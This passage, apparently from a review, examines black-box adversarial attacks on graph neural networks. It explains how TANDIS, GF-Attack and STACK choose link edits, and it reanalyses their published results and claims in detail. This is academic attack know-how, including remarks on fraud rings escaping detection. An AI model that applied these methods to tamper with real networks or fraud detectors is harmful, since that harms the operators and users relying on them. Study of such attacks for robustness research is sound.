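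Two steps suit the example of the two neighbours that share eight nodes, because the large reward for the second deletion counts directly towards the value of the first. If three neighbours shared the same nodes, the large reward would come with the third deletion and would affect the value of the first only through the network's estimate, which is unreliable early in training.

TANDIS chooses edits with an $\epsilon$-greedy rule. With a small probability $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in the GIN), the agent makes a random edit; otherwise it makes the edit with the highest estimated $Q$. The random edits give it a chance to correct estimates that are too low. TANDIS stores the results in a replay memory and draws training examples from it. Sharma et al. run 100 episodes of 10 steps and use 40% of the nodes as training targets, so a single network has to learn edits that work for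 many targets.

The earlier attack RL-S2V also uses deep Q-learning, and the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) classes it as a variant of the 2017 method. In the version in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), the agent receives a reward only after its last edit, which is 1 if the victim's prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. This reward directly measures the attacker's goal, but the attacker needs the victim's answers and the true label to compute it. TANDIS needs neither, and its agent gets feedback after every edit, but that feedback measures distortion instead of wrong predictions.

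Sharma and colleagues had to train RL-S2V from scratch for each budget, with 100,000 steps each time, whereas they could use one TANDIS network for all budgets. However, the TANDIS network does not take the number of edits left as an input, so it makes the same first edit whether the budget is 1 or 20. In the example above, an attacker with one edit should delete $t$–$p$ and an attacker with two should delete $t$–$v$, so the network's first edit must be wrong for at least one of these budgets.

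### Two networks, and the need for features

The GIN and the Q-network both compute vectors for nodes, but they cannot easily swap roles. The GIN identifies each node by its position in a list, so it has no input for a node that was absent during training. This is acceptable because the attacker uses the GIN only to compute the reward while training the agent. The attacker trains the GIN separately and then freezes it so that the reward does not change while the agent is learning from it.

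The graph may have changed between training and the attack, so the Q-network starts from node features, such as the words in a paper, which are available as soon as a new node appears. Nodes with similar features and neighborhoods get similar vectors, so what the agent has learned about one can carry over to another.

This flexibility is limited because the input layer must match the number of features. A network trained on Cora cannot run on CiteSeer, which has a larger vocabulary, so an attacker would have to retrain it or find a common set of features. On a graph with no features, the attacker would need a substitute, such as each node's number of links.

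The features also play a limited part in the attack. They help the network predict the reward, but the reward comes from the GIN, which uses only links and node identities. Like the Jaccard distance, the reward does not directly account for whether two papers use similar words.

### What one attack costs

At attack time, the GCN computes the vectors of all nodes, the small network scores every possible edit at the target, and the attacker makes the highest-scoring edit. The attacker repeats these steps on the edited graph until the budget is used up. They no longer require the GIN, the random walks or the rewards. The search is still greedy, in that it never reverses an edit, but it ranks edits by their predicted long-term value.

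One such forward pass handles each link and each node a fixed number of times. For a budget $B$, a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ links therefore costs

$$O\big(B(|E| + |V|)\big)$$

where the $O$ means that constant factors do not count. On PubMed, $|E| + |V|$ is about 64,000, so even 20 edits are little work for a modern computer. The cost rises in proportion to the size of the graph and to the budget, and the search does not become harder when the effects of different links overlap. That is possible despite the hardness of maximising distortion because the procedure makes no promise about how good its edits are.

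Sharma and colleagues ran their experiments on one machine with a single Nvidia V100 graphics card. Their comparisons of search methods come out as follows:

| Search | Training before the attack | Result relative to TANDIS |
|---|---|---|
| TANDIS | up to three hours | – |
| Greedy search on the smooth score | the GIN only | about 20% more effective on ten targets, over 10,000 times slower |
| GF-Attack | none | over 1,000 times slower on PubMed |
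| RL-S2V | separate for each budget | unfinished after ten hours on PubMed for budgets above one |

The speed comparison with GF-Attack leaves out the time needed to train TANDIS, which makes a large difference to an attacker with few targets. GF-Attack scores links by their effect on the graph filter and can start immediately. In *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019) measured 12.78 seconds per node on CiteSeer. At that speed, GF-Attack could attack about 850 nodes in three hours. It would be faster than TANDIS for attacking a single account, but much slower for tens of thousands.

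Some of the gap may also come from how GF-Attack was implemented. Sharma et al. give its running time as $O(B|V|^2)$, which grows with the budget $B$. But the algorithm Chang et al. published scores each candidate link once and then takes as many of the top links as the budget allows, so a larger budget should add almost nothing to its running time. The factor of 1,000 is therefore accurate for the two programs Sharma et al. ran, but it may not apply to the methods in general.

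The claim that RL-S2V is slow is better supported. Chang and colleagues timed it at 222.80 seconds per node, about 17 times as long as GF-Attack, and a longer version of their work, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021), also found GF-Attack much faster. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) tested RL-S2V on the related task of labelling whole graphs. The attack it proposed was orders of magnitude faster, in part because RL-S2V has to query the victim model repeatedly to learn how to attack.

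That comparison also showed that random edits were "a very strong baseline" when the attacker could query the victim often enough, which is a reason for caution about learned search in general. A TANDIS attacker cannot query the victim, but could do without Q-learning by drawing thousands of random sets of edits, computing the distortion of each and keeping the best.

### Learned search against greedy search

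The comparison with greedy search is the most direct test of the Q-learning, because both methods use the same smooth score. The learned search was faster but did less damage than greedy search. In these tests, any benefit from looking ahead to avoid greedy search's traps was evidently smaller than the loss from replacing exact scores with a network's predictions.

The evidence for the size of that loss is weak. Each graph has only ten targets, so one or two nodes could account for a 20% difference. Accuracy also measures the search only indirectly, since greedy search may have found either edits with higher scores or edits with similar scores that happened to fool the victim more often.

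Most of the difference in speed comes from the design of the two methods. To make one edit on Cora, greedy search has to run the GIN on a separate edited graph for each of 2,707 candidates, while TANDIS scores all of them after a single pass of its GCN. This should make TANDIS a few thousand times faster, and extra work per candidate could plausibly account for the rest of the difference. The difference matters little to an attacker with only one valuable target. If TANDIS needed a tenth of a second for a node, greedy search would need about 17 minutes.

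A greedy search on the Jaccard distance itself would take much less computation because it needs no GIN. On Cora, an added link brings in about five nodes on average, so checking every possible addition takes around 13,500 look-ups, or well under a second. The factor of 10,000 does not apply to this search. If its edits did as much harm as TANDIS's, there would be little reason to train either network.

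*A Benchmark Study of Deep-RL Methods for Maximum Coverage Problems over Graphs* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) suggests taking that possibility seriously. It tested learned search on choosing a fixed number of nodes that, together with their neighbours, cover as much of a graph as possible. An attacker who can only add links at a target, and who wants to distort its two-hop neighbourhood, faces almost the same problem.

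Liang and colleagues compared three deep Q-learning methods with Lazy Greedy, a faster form of greedy search. The three included the 2017 method and GCOMB, which two of the inventors of TANDIS, Medya and Sayan Ranu, helped invent. GCOMB's results came close to those of greedy search on many graphs but fell well short on others. GCOMB was up to 100 times faster than ordinary greedy search when the budget was small, but Lazy Greedy was more than ten times faster than GCOMB, even without counting GCOMB's training time. The 2017 method took about seven hours to train. Lazy Greedy could have solved the problem 5,750 times in those seven hours on a social network with 117 million links.

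Lazy Greedy saves time by storing how much each candidate edit would have added in earlier rounds. Under diminishing returns, that amount cannot rise, so the search can skip any candidate whose stored value is below the current best. This shortcut is safe for an attacker who only adds links and maximises the Jaccard distance. If the attacker can also delete links, an edit that was nearly worthless can become the best one available, and the shortcut may miss it. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence against learned search when the attacker is a bot owner who can only send friend requests, but weaker evidence when the attacker can also delete links.

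None of these comparisons includes the true optimum, so it is unknown how far TANDIS or greedy search falls short of it. Exhaustive search could find the optimum for very small budgets: a computer that ran the GIN a thousand times a second could score all 3.7 million pairs of edits at a Cora target in about an hour. This quickly becomes infeasible at larger budgets, where planning ahead should matter most.

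## What the TANDIS experiments found

Neighbourhood distortion is a surrogate, so the case for TANDIS depends on whether its edits cause trained models to make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues tested this on the three citation graphs, with all five victim models and all three tasks. For node classification, they trained each victim on 10% of the nodes, kept another 10% for validation and attacked the remaining 80% one at a time. For each of the two pair tasks, they used 10% of the pairs for training, 10% for validation and 30% as targets. Budgets ranged from 1 to 20 edits. On PubMed, which is larger, they attacked a random tenth of the test set and averaged five runs.

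TANDIS chooses its edits without information about the model, so it makes the same edits to a given graph for all five victim models. Any difference in how much accuracy they lose therefore comes from the models themselves.

### The measure and the rivals

The results are relative accuracy drops, meaning accuracy lost to the attack as a percentage of accuracy before it. On Cora, the GCN classified 81.6% of papers correctly before the attack, and one edit per target caused a relative drop of 19.2%. Accuracy therefore fell to about 65.9% (81.6 × (1 − 0.192)), a loss of 15.7 percentage points.

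A 19.2% drop also means that the GCN misclassified at least 19.2% of the papers it had previously classified correctly. The true share may be slightly higher, because an edit sometimes corrects a wrong prediction by accident, which offsets some of the new errors.

Sharma and colleagues compared TANDIS mainly with RL-S2V and GF-Attack. Both normally need something that a strict black-box attacker lacks, so they had to be adapted. The researchers trained RL-S2V against a surrogate GCN and used its edits on all five victim models. GF-Attack needs to know the victim's graph filter, and they gave it the GCN's filter every time. This is reasonable because the GCN is the obvious guess for an attacker who doesn't know the model, but it gave GF-Attack the right filter for only one victim and a wrong or approximate one for the other four.

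### Node classification on Cora and CiteSeer

The table gives relative accuracy drops from the 2021 version of the paper, with TANDIS first and GF-Attack second in each cell.

| Graph and edits | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | GNNGuard | P-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1 | 19.2 / 5.0 | 2.6 / 2.9 | 8.0 / 1.7 | 12.6 / 2.5 | 4.9 / 3.3 |
| Cora, 5 | 42.5 / 22.6 | 14.5 / 16.8 | 21.5 / 21.5 | 26.7 / 20.6 | 29.5 / 15.1 |
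| Cora, 10 | 47.2 / 36.3 | 23.0 / 25.2 | 35.2 / 34.6 | 31.9 / 30.0 | 60.0 / 25.0 |
| Cora, 20 | 58.1 / 53.6 | 40.5 / 38.0 | 53.4 / 48.3 | 42.0 / 42.0 | 81.1 / 45.8 |
| CiteSeer, 1 | 33.2 / 4.9 | 10.8 / 4.9 | 6.9 / 20.8 | 7.5 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 3.7 |
| CiteSeer, 5 | 44.9 / 35.5 | 23.1 / 22.0 | 26.4 / 34.7 | 13.6 / 18.0 | 10.7 / 14.8 |
| CiteSeer, 10 | 54.4 / 52.8 | 31.1 / 30.0 | 44.9 / 44.8 | 22.7 / 28.4 | 19.6 / 24.9 |
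| CiteSeer, 20 | 61.2 / 67.5 | 40.6 / 38.1 | 65.4 / 61.4 | 37.1 / 39.2 | 38.7 / 37.8 |

The attack works without knowledge of the model, but its effect varies greatly between models. On Cora, one edit per target reduces the GCN's accuracy by 19.2% and GraphSAGE's by only 2.6%. With 20 edits, the reductions are 58.1% and 40.5%.

P-GNN has the largest relative drop in accuracy in the table. With 20 edits on Cora, its accuracy falls by 81.1%, from 78.3% to about 14.8%. This is hardly better than random guessing among the seven subjects, which would score about 14.3% because Sharma and colleagues balanced the labels in their test set. The result is striking because P-GNN is the only attacked model that does not gather information hop by hop. On CiteSeer, however, 20 edits reduce P-GNN's accuracy by only 38.7%. The reason for the difference is not obvious, since both datasets are sparse citation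 graphs and P-GNN was about as accurate on CiteSeer before the attack (74.6%).

Twenty edits is a very large budget on these graphs. The attacker could delete all four links of an average Cora paper and add 16 false ones. Only the paper's own words would then be genuine evidence of its label, and it would be debatable whether the original label was still correct. The rows for one and five edits better show the effect of small, plausible tampering.

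Five edits can remove every link from an average paper in Cora, so deleting all of a paper's links is a simple baseline. It might cause a relative drop in accuracy of about 32%, the gap on Cora between Kipf and Welling's GCN and their words-only network. With five edits against the GCN, TANDIS causes a larger drop (42.5%) and GF-Attack a smaller one (22.6%). The 32% estimate is rough, because a GCN whose target has lost its links is not the same as a network trained on words alone, and Kipf and Welling also trained on fewer labels. Testing this baseline directly would have taken little compute and shown how much of the damage at five edits requires any search.

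In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues compared TANDIS with two other simple baselines, random edits and edits chosen by the number of links a node has. TANDIS did more damage than either in every node-classification test on Cora and CiteSeer.

TANDIS also did more damage than RL-S2V in 16 of 20 comparisons, which cover only one and five edits because RL-S2V was too slow for larger budgets. The largest exception is GNNGuard on CiteSeer, where five edits by RL-S2V caused a drop of 28.6%, about twice the 13.6% from TANDIS. RL-S2V had the advantage of training its surrogate on real labels, so the overall result shows that an attack without labels can beat one that has them. But RL-S2V was usually weaker than GF-Attack too, which also works without labels, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless to an attacker.

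### Counting wins against GF-Attack

TANDIS causes a larger drop than GF-Attack in 27 of the table's 40 comparisons, ties in 2, and causes a smaller drop in 11. TANDIS's lead is much clearer on Cora (15 wins, 2 ties and 3 losses) than on CiteSeer (12 wins and 8 losses).

Nine of TANDIS's 27 wins are by less than two percentage points, compared with one of its 11 losses. On CiteSeer with ten edits, for example, it beats GF-Attack against the GAT by 44.9% to 44.8%. Without these narrow results, TANDIS has 18 wins and 10 losses.

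The table has no error bars, so it is hard to know which differences would appear again in a second run. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) repeated attacks over five random splits of the nodes, with three runs per split, which gives some idea of how much such results vary. For one-edit attacks on GNNGuard on Cora, the standard deviations were between 2.6 and 5.0 percentage points. They attacked only 50 nodes per run, and Sharma and colleagues attacked far more, which should reduce the noise. But attacking more nodes does not average out the variation that comes from training the victim model on different splits.

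The 40 comparisons are not independent, because they cover only ten pairings of a model with a graph, each tested at four budgets. An attack that works well on a model at ten edits will usually work well at 20. When the results are averaged over the four budgets, TANDIS leads in six pairings and GF-Attack in four.

### The claim of "up to 50% more effective"

In the abstract of the published version, Sharma and colleagues describe TANDIS as "on average, up to 50% more effective" than the best existing techniques. In the body of the 2021 version, they write that its average drop is more than 50% higher than GF-Attack's, which makes 50% a minimum rather than a maximum. They do not show the calculation. The second statement comes after the results for all three tasks, so it may include link prediction and pairwise classification.

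For node classification, the answer depends on how one averages:

| Method, over the 40 comparisons | Advantage of TANDIS |
|---|---|
| Average the drops first (31.3% and 27.0%), then divide | 16% |
| Divide within each comparison, then average the ratios | 55% |
| Median of the 40 ratios | 6% |

The second method gives roughly the advertised figure, but that result depends heavily on a few comparisons in which the denominator, GF-Attack's drop, is tiny. Against the GCN on CiteSeer, one edit by TANDIS causes a drop of 33.2% and one by GF-Attack a drop of 4.9%, a ratio of 6.8. The ratio averages 2.8 over the ten comparisons with one edit and 1.13 over the other 30. So TANDIS is much better than GF-Attack at choosing a single edit and slightly better when it has several. On CiteSeer with five edits or more, GF-Attack is slightly better on average.

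The lead also comes mostly from a few victim models. Half of the total difference comes from P-GNN on Cora, and nearly all of the rest comes from the GCN on the two graphs. In the remaining 28 comparisons, the average drops differ by about a tenth of a point.

GF-Attack had only the GCN's filter. This handicap cannot explain its losses against the GCN itself, where it lost seven of eight comparisons. It may well explain the result for P-GNN on Cora, because P-GNN does not use a filter of this kind. GF-Attack roughly matched TANDIS against GraphSAGE, GAT and GNNGuard despite being set up for the GCN, so a version tuned to each of these models could plausibly have beaten TANDIS. But tuning it would require knowing the type of model under attack, which a strict black-box attacker does not know.

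### Link prediction and pairwise classification

TANDIS led more consistently on the two pair tasks. In link prediction on Cora and CiteSeer, it caused larger drops in performance than GF-Attack for most models and budgets. The exceptions were GAT and P-GNN on CiteSeer, where the two attacks did similar damage. In pairwise node classification, the only exception was GAT on CiteSeer, where the damage was again similar. Sharma and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving the numbers, so the size of the lead is hard to state exactly.

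These are arguably the most important results in the paper, because they test the claim that the attacker need not know the task. The attack is the same as before. In Cora, where each node is a paper, distorting a node's neighborhood makes a classifier worse at predicting that paper's subject. It also makes other models worse at predicting the paper's citations and whether it shares a subject with another paper.

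The drops are smaller than for node classification. Sharma and colleagues infer that node classification is easier to attack, and suggest that this is why GF-Attack performs about as well as TANDIS on it. This inference is shaky because relative drops tend to be larger on tasks with more labels. If an attack reduces a model from 80% accuracy to guessing, the relative drop is 37.5% on a pair task, where guessing scores 50%, but 82% on a task with seven equally common subjects, where guessing scores about 14%. An attack could push accuracy below the level of guessing, but one would expect most of the damage to occur above that level. The attacker also edits links at only one member of each pair, so half of the model's evidence may be nearly intact.

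### One edit on PubMed

GF-Attack was too slow to run on PubMed with larger edit budgets, so the comparison there covers only one edit per target. TANDIS again ranks first in every setting.

| Task on PubMed | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | GNNGuard | P-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 41.6 / 36.9 | 9.7 / 3.8 | 20.9 / 36.5 | 13.7 / 11.7 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Link prediction | 3.5 / 5.6 | 3.4 / 4.4 | 7.4 / 6.4 | – | – |
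| Pairwise classification | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 0.4 | – | – |

TANDIS leads in eight of the 11 comparisons, but GF-Attack leads on link prediction for two of the three models. In pairwise classification, TANDIS does at least three times as much damage as GF-Attack, but the largest drop from either is only 1.8%. One false link per paper would therefore do little harm to an operator who used PubMed only for that task.

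The node-classification row is stranger. A single edit takes the GCN's accuracy from 86.2% to about 50%, while P-GNN barely changes. GF-Attack has almost the same effect on the GCN as TANDIS, and this can be checked against the results that Chang and colleagues published when they introduced GF-Attack. They also attacked a two-layer GCN with one edit per target, and also trained it on 10% of the nodes. Their losses, converted to relative drops, look quite different:

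| One edit against a GCN | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF-Attack, in Chang and colleagues | 9.5 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| GF-Attack, in Sharma and colleagues | 5.0 | 4.9 | 36.9 |
| RL-S2V, in Chang and colleagues | 6.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| RL-S2V, in Sharma and colleagues | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Random edits, in Chang and colleagues | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| TANDIS, in Sharma and colleagues | 19.2 | 33.2 | 41.6 |

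Sharma and colleagues found GF-Attack to be about half as strong on Cora and CiteSeer as its original paper reported, and nearly four times as strong on PubMed. The gap on PubMed is far larger than most differences between the attacks. The two sets of experiments must differ in the training of the victim models, the choice of test nodes or the code, but it is unclear from the published descriptions which.

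RL-S2V did worse against their GCN on PubMed than on the other graphs, though it should have done well if that GCN was simply unusually fragile. The GCN may have been sensitive only to added links. Chang and colleagues describe RL-S2V as limited to deleting links, and if Sharma and colleagues ran it that way, it could not have exploited this weakness.

Using the higher figures for GF-Attack on Cora and CiteSeer, a single TANDIS edit still does about twice as much damage to a GCN as GF-Attack does on Cora, and about three times as much on CiteSeer. These ratios are roughly half the 3.8 and 6.8 reported in the TANDIS paper.

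### How well the tests fit the claims

The experiments' main strength is that they test transfer directly. Many papers on attacks test edits chosen with one model on one or two similar models. These experiments test the same attack on three tasks and five models, including one built on a different principle and one built to resist tampering. A handful of large drops in performance would be enough to show that a strict black-box attacker *can* do serious damage, and the tables contain many.

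Sharma and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that hiding the model, the task and the labels does "not impart any additional security". Supporting this would require comparing TANDIS with a strong attack that uses the hidden information, and RL-S2V is not a strong attack. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues allows a rough comparison. With one edit against a GCN, six attacks that use real labels flipped between 26% and 32% of predictions on Cora, while TANDIS caused a drop of 19.2%. On CiteSeer, they flipped between 23% and 35%, compared with a drop of 33.2% for TANDIS. The two papers chose their targets differently, so small gaps are not meaningful. Labels may give an attacker some advantage on Cora, but there is no sign of one on CiteSeer.

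Ngo and colleagues also say that a sound test of an attack needs properly tuned victim models, averages over several random splits with standard deviations, varied targets, and both ordinary and defended victims. The TANDIS experiments do well on the variety of targets and victims, since they attack nearly every test node on the smaller graphs and include GNNGuard as a defended victim. The victims' accuracy before the attack is also normal for these graphs, so there is no sign that Sharma and colleagues chose weak models. However, they don't report standard deviations, which is the clearest failure.

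Ngo and colleagues find that nodes with many links are harder to attack. Such nodes are rare in citation graphs, so averaging over attacks on every node mostly reflects papers with a few links. The average could hide almost complete failure against the best-connected nodes, which might be the most valuable targets in a social or financial network.

TANDIS is designed to work on graphs it has not seen, but Sharma and colleagues report no test in which they train the attack on one graph and use it on another. They trained the Q-network on 40% of a graph's nodes and tested on up to 80%, so some nodes were presumably in both groups. The overlap is fair because the training needs no labels and a real attacker could do the same. However, the experiments don't show how well the attack would work on a graph that has changed a lot since training.

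The victim models, too, were probably trained with their targets' genuine links, because all the nodes come from one graph. *EvA* (2025), which proposes another graph attack, avoids this setup because a model could become perfectly robust just by memorising the clean graph. Nothing in particular would make an ordinary GCN do that, but if it happened to any extent, the measured drops would understate the damage TANDIS can do on new data.

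All three graphs are also small, homophilous citation networks. On a heterophilous graph, a model may learn not to assume that neighbours share a label, so the drops on Cora are a poor guide to the effect of the same edits there.

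## Other attacks made without the model, the labels or the task

Neighbourhood distortion is one of several quantities that an attacker can compute without the model's output. GF-Attack, the main baseline in the TANDIS experiments, measures how much a link changes the graph filter, the matrix a GNN uses to mix the features of connected nodes. STACK does the same with a filter general enough to cover several families of models. Structack instead uses a simple rule, joining poorly connected nodes that are far apart. Two attacks from 2026 restrict the attacker in other ways but let it use labels or see the model's output.

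### GF-Attack and the graph filter

Chang and colleagues noticed that many models have the same form. The model mixes features across links and then applies learned weights:

$$\tilde{X} = h(S)\,X, \qquad Z = \sigma(\tilde{X}\,\Theta)$$

Here $X$ holds the nodes' features, $S$ is a matrix computed from the links, $h$ is a polynomial (such as $S^2$ for two rounds of mixing), $\Theta$ holds the learned weights and $Z$ is the output. The attacker cannot see $\Theta$ but can compute the filter $h(S)$ given the links and the right formula, so GF-Attack is designed to damage the filter.

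The measure of damage relies on eigenvectors. An eigenvector of the filter is a pattern of node values that the filter only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In a graph of two linked nodes, the filter that Chang and colleagues use for a one-layer GCN gives each node the sum of the two values, so values of 5 and 3 both become 8. The common part (4, 4) doubles and the difference (1, −1) vanishes, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. In larger graphs, too, patterns with large eigenvalues vary little between neighbours, while patterns with small eigenvalues tend to alternate from one neighbour to the next.

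The vectors that trained models produce usually have low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of their content. GF-Attack tries to undo this. Its loss is the part of the filtered features that lies outside the $T$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(S')X - h(S')_T X \rVert_F^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_{i>T} \lambda_i'^{\,2}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i>T} \lVert u_i^{\top} X \rVert^2\Big)$$

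Here $S'$ comes from the edited graph, and $h(S')_T$ keeps only the top $T$ patterns. $\lambda_i'$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the filter, numbered from the largest eigenvalue down. The squared norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The attacker maximises the right-hand side because it is easier to compute. In the experiments, the sums cover the 128 smallest eigenvalues.

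The exact loss weights each eigenvalue by how strongly the features follow its pattern, but the shortcut uses a bound that multiplies two separate sums. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*, the longer version of the work, computes the second sum with the eigenvectors of the clean graph. That sum is therefore the same for every candidate link, so the features cannot affect which link ranks highest. Chang and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for ignoring features, but by this formula their own attack also chooses its edits from the links alone.

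Computing all eigenvalues again for each of the 2,707 possible links at a Cora target would be slow. GF-Attack uses a standard approximation from perturbation theory, which for a single link between nodes $p$ and $q$ is

$$\lambda_i' \approx \lambda_i + \Delta\left(2u_{ip}u_{iq} - \lambda_i\,(u_{ip}^2 + u_{iq}^2)\right)$$

Here, $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix, $u_{ip}$ is the value of pattern $i$ at node $p$, and $\Delta$ is 1 for an added link and −1 for a deleted one. The attacker uses the formula to score every possible link at the target, then flips the highest-scoring links up to the budget.

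The scores describe the whole graph and don't measure how the target's own vector changes. The target matters only because the attacker limits the candidates to the target's links. Distortion, by contrast, describes the target's surroundings.

### One-edit results, and why the family of model matters

Chang and colleagues tested GF-Attack on four models: GCN, SGC, DeepWalk and LINE. SGC is a GCN without the non-linear function. DeepWalk and LINE learn a vector for each node from the links alone, and DeepWalk does this using random walks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on Cora with one edit per target. The competing attack, $\mathcal{A}_{class}$, was designed for DeepWalk.

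| Attack | GCN | SGC | DeepWalk | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit | 1.90 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
| Edit chosen by number of links | 2.21 | 4.42 | 3.08 | 12.40 |
| RL-S2V | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 10.38 |
| $\mathcal{A}_{class}$ | 3.62 | 2.96 | 6.29 | 7.55 |
| GF-Attack | 7.60 | 9.73 | 5.31 | 13.27 |

Across the three citation graphs, GF-Attack did the most damage in ten of 12 comparisons and narrowly lost the other two, both on DeepWalk, to $\mathcal{A}_{class}$. A GCN on Cora lost 7.60 points, four times as much as with a random edit. But against LINE on Cora, an attacker could get almost the same result by counting links.

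In these tests the attacker still had to know the victim model's family, because the filter depends on it. For a GCN with $K$ layers, an eigenvector of the normalised adjacency matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has eigenvalue $(1+\lambda)^K$ in the filter. For DeepWalk, the filter averages several powers of a different matrix. Chang and colleagues therefore wrote one loss for GCN and SGC and another for DeepWalk and LINE, and an attacker has to choose between them.

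The longer version relaxes this requirement by using the GCN loss against every victim model. GF-Attack still did the most damage in 14 of 15 comparisons, with the models retrained after the edit. DeepWalk on Cora lost 9.95 points, compared with 1.84 for a random edit. So the attack can work even when the attacker guesses the wrong model family, although the theory gives no reason to expect that.

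A real attacker also doesn't know the number of layers, $K$. The longer version contains a proof that the loss for a deep GCN is a lower bound on the loss for a shallower one, provided that the eigenvalues in the sum are negative. An attacker can therefore assume many layers and know that the true loss is at least as large as the computed one. However, a lower bound need not rank the links in the same order as the true loss. The experiments are more convincing than the proof, because on CiteSeer the attack that assumed five layers was the most effective in most cases, even against shallower models.

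### STACK and a filter for many models

Xu and colleagues wanted a filter that requires no guess about the family. They define

$$S = D^{-\alpha} A\, D^{-1+\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from each node to itself, and $D$ holds the row sums of $A$. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the filter of a GCN, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the matrix that describes random walks. The attacker would like to find the edits that change the filter most, as measured by $\lVert (S')^k - S^k \rVert_F$, where $k$ is the number of hops.

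This quantity depends on $\alpha$, which the attacker does not know. The eigenvalues of $S$, however, are the same for every $\alpha$. STACK therefore maximises a lower bound that uses only eigenvalues:

$$\left|\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\lambda_i')^{2k}} - \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^{2k}}\,\right|$$

The bound for the GCN's filter follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance between two matrices is at least the difference between their sizes. An edit could rearrange the filter a lot without changing its overall size, and the bound would not reflect the change. This seems to be uncommon in practice. On three graphs, Xu and colleagues found correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 between the original objective and their approximation of the bound.

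STACK searches for edits as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 pairs of nodes at random as candidates.
2. Estimate how much each flip would change the eigenvalues, with the same kind of formula as GF-Attack.
3. Flip the link with the highest score.
4. Update the estimates of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and repeat until the budget is used up.

The update in step 4 lets the search account for overlap between the effects of different links, which GF-Attack ignores. But the errors in the estimates build up. Exact eigenvectors satisfy $U^{\top} D\, U = I$ when properly scaled, so STACK checks how far its estimates are from this and recomputes them exactly when the average error exceeds 0.03. Xu and colleagues call this a restart.

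STACK is an untargeted attack that could change up to 10% of all links in the node-classification tests. Xu and colleagues measured the loss in macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the labels. They tested the attack on a GCN, node2vec (a random-walk method similar to DeepWalk) and label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links without training a network. Cora-ML is a citation graph closely related to Cora. The telecom graph comes from China Telecom call logs and has 34,210 users and 187,845 links. Its fraudsters are users who had been reported to Baidu or Qihoo 360.

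| Loss in macro-F1 (%) | Random edits | GF-Attack | STACK | White-box attack built for GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 1.97 | 1.34 | 5.27 | 11.36 |
| Cora-ML, node2vec | 6.37 | 5.76 | 8.29 | 1.43 |
| Cora-ML, label propagation | 4.10 | 3.18 | 7.13 | 1.05 |
| Telecom, GCN | 1.90 | 1.90 | 4.24 | 5.57 |
| Telecom, node2vec | 4.95 | 5.01 | 6.88 | 1.01 |
| Telecom, label propagation | 4.04 | 4.45 | 5.97 | 1.57 |

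The white-box result for node2vec in the last column (1.43%) comes from an attack built for a different model, the GCN. Another group introduced that attack in an earlier paper, and Xu and colleagues extended it to the other two models. The 1.43% shows how badly edits that suit one model can carry over to another, not that an attacker with full knowledge of node2vec does less harm than one who knows nothing (8.29%). An attack designed for node2vec with full knowledge of it might do far more damage.

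The GCN rows are a fairer guide to how much a lack of knowledge weakens an attack. On Cora-ML, STACK caused a little under half the loss of the white-box attack, and on the telecom graph about three quarters. On Polblogs, a graph of political blogs, it did more damage than the white-box attack (5.32% against 3.88%). An attacker with full knowledge could do at least as well as STACK, so this particular white-box attack is evidently not the strongest possible.

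Random edits are surprisingly strong against node2vec. They account for 6.37 of STACK's 8.29 points on Cora-ML, so the search added less than two points. On the telecom graph, a budget of 10% means about 18,800 false or missing call relationships, which would be hard for a fraud ring to carry out and causes a loss of only 4% to 7%. That loss is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how many fraudsters would escape, which is what the ring would care about.

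STACK's tests also help separate the effect of its objective from that of its search. A stripped-down version that scores each link once, as GF-Attack does, lowered the GCN's performance on Cora-ML by 4.03%. Updating the scores after each edit increased the drop to 5.02%, and restarts increased it to 5.27%. GF-Attack caused a drop of only 1.34%, less than random edits did. Most of STACK's lead over GF-Attack therefore seems to come from its objective, with a smaller share from the more careful search. However, the comparison puts GF-Attack at a disadvantage, because Xu and colleagues used a targeted attack to pick links across the whole graph.

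Accounting for spectral change also slightly improves an attack that has labels. When Xu and colleagues added their bound to Nettack's objective, the share of misclassified targets on Cora-ML rose from 53% to 57%, or about one more of the 30 targets.

### Whole graphs and the question of retraining

Xu and colleagues also attacked graph classification, in which a model predicts a label for an entire graph. They used two collections of protein graphs, Proteins and Enzymes, and let the attacker change 20% of the links. The abstract gives an F1 loss of 29.5%, which is the average of STACK's four results:

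| Loss in macro-F1 (%) | Random edits | STACK |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins, GIN | 9.05 | 13.53 |
| Proteins, Diffpool | 24.13 | 24.88 |
| Enzymes, GIN | 32.76 | 39.90 |
| Enzymes, Diffpool | 38.09 | 39.62 |

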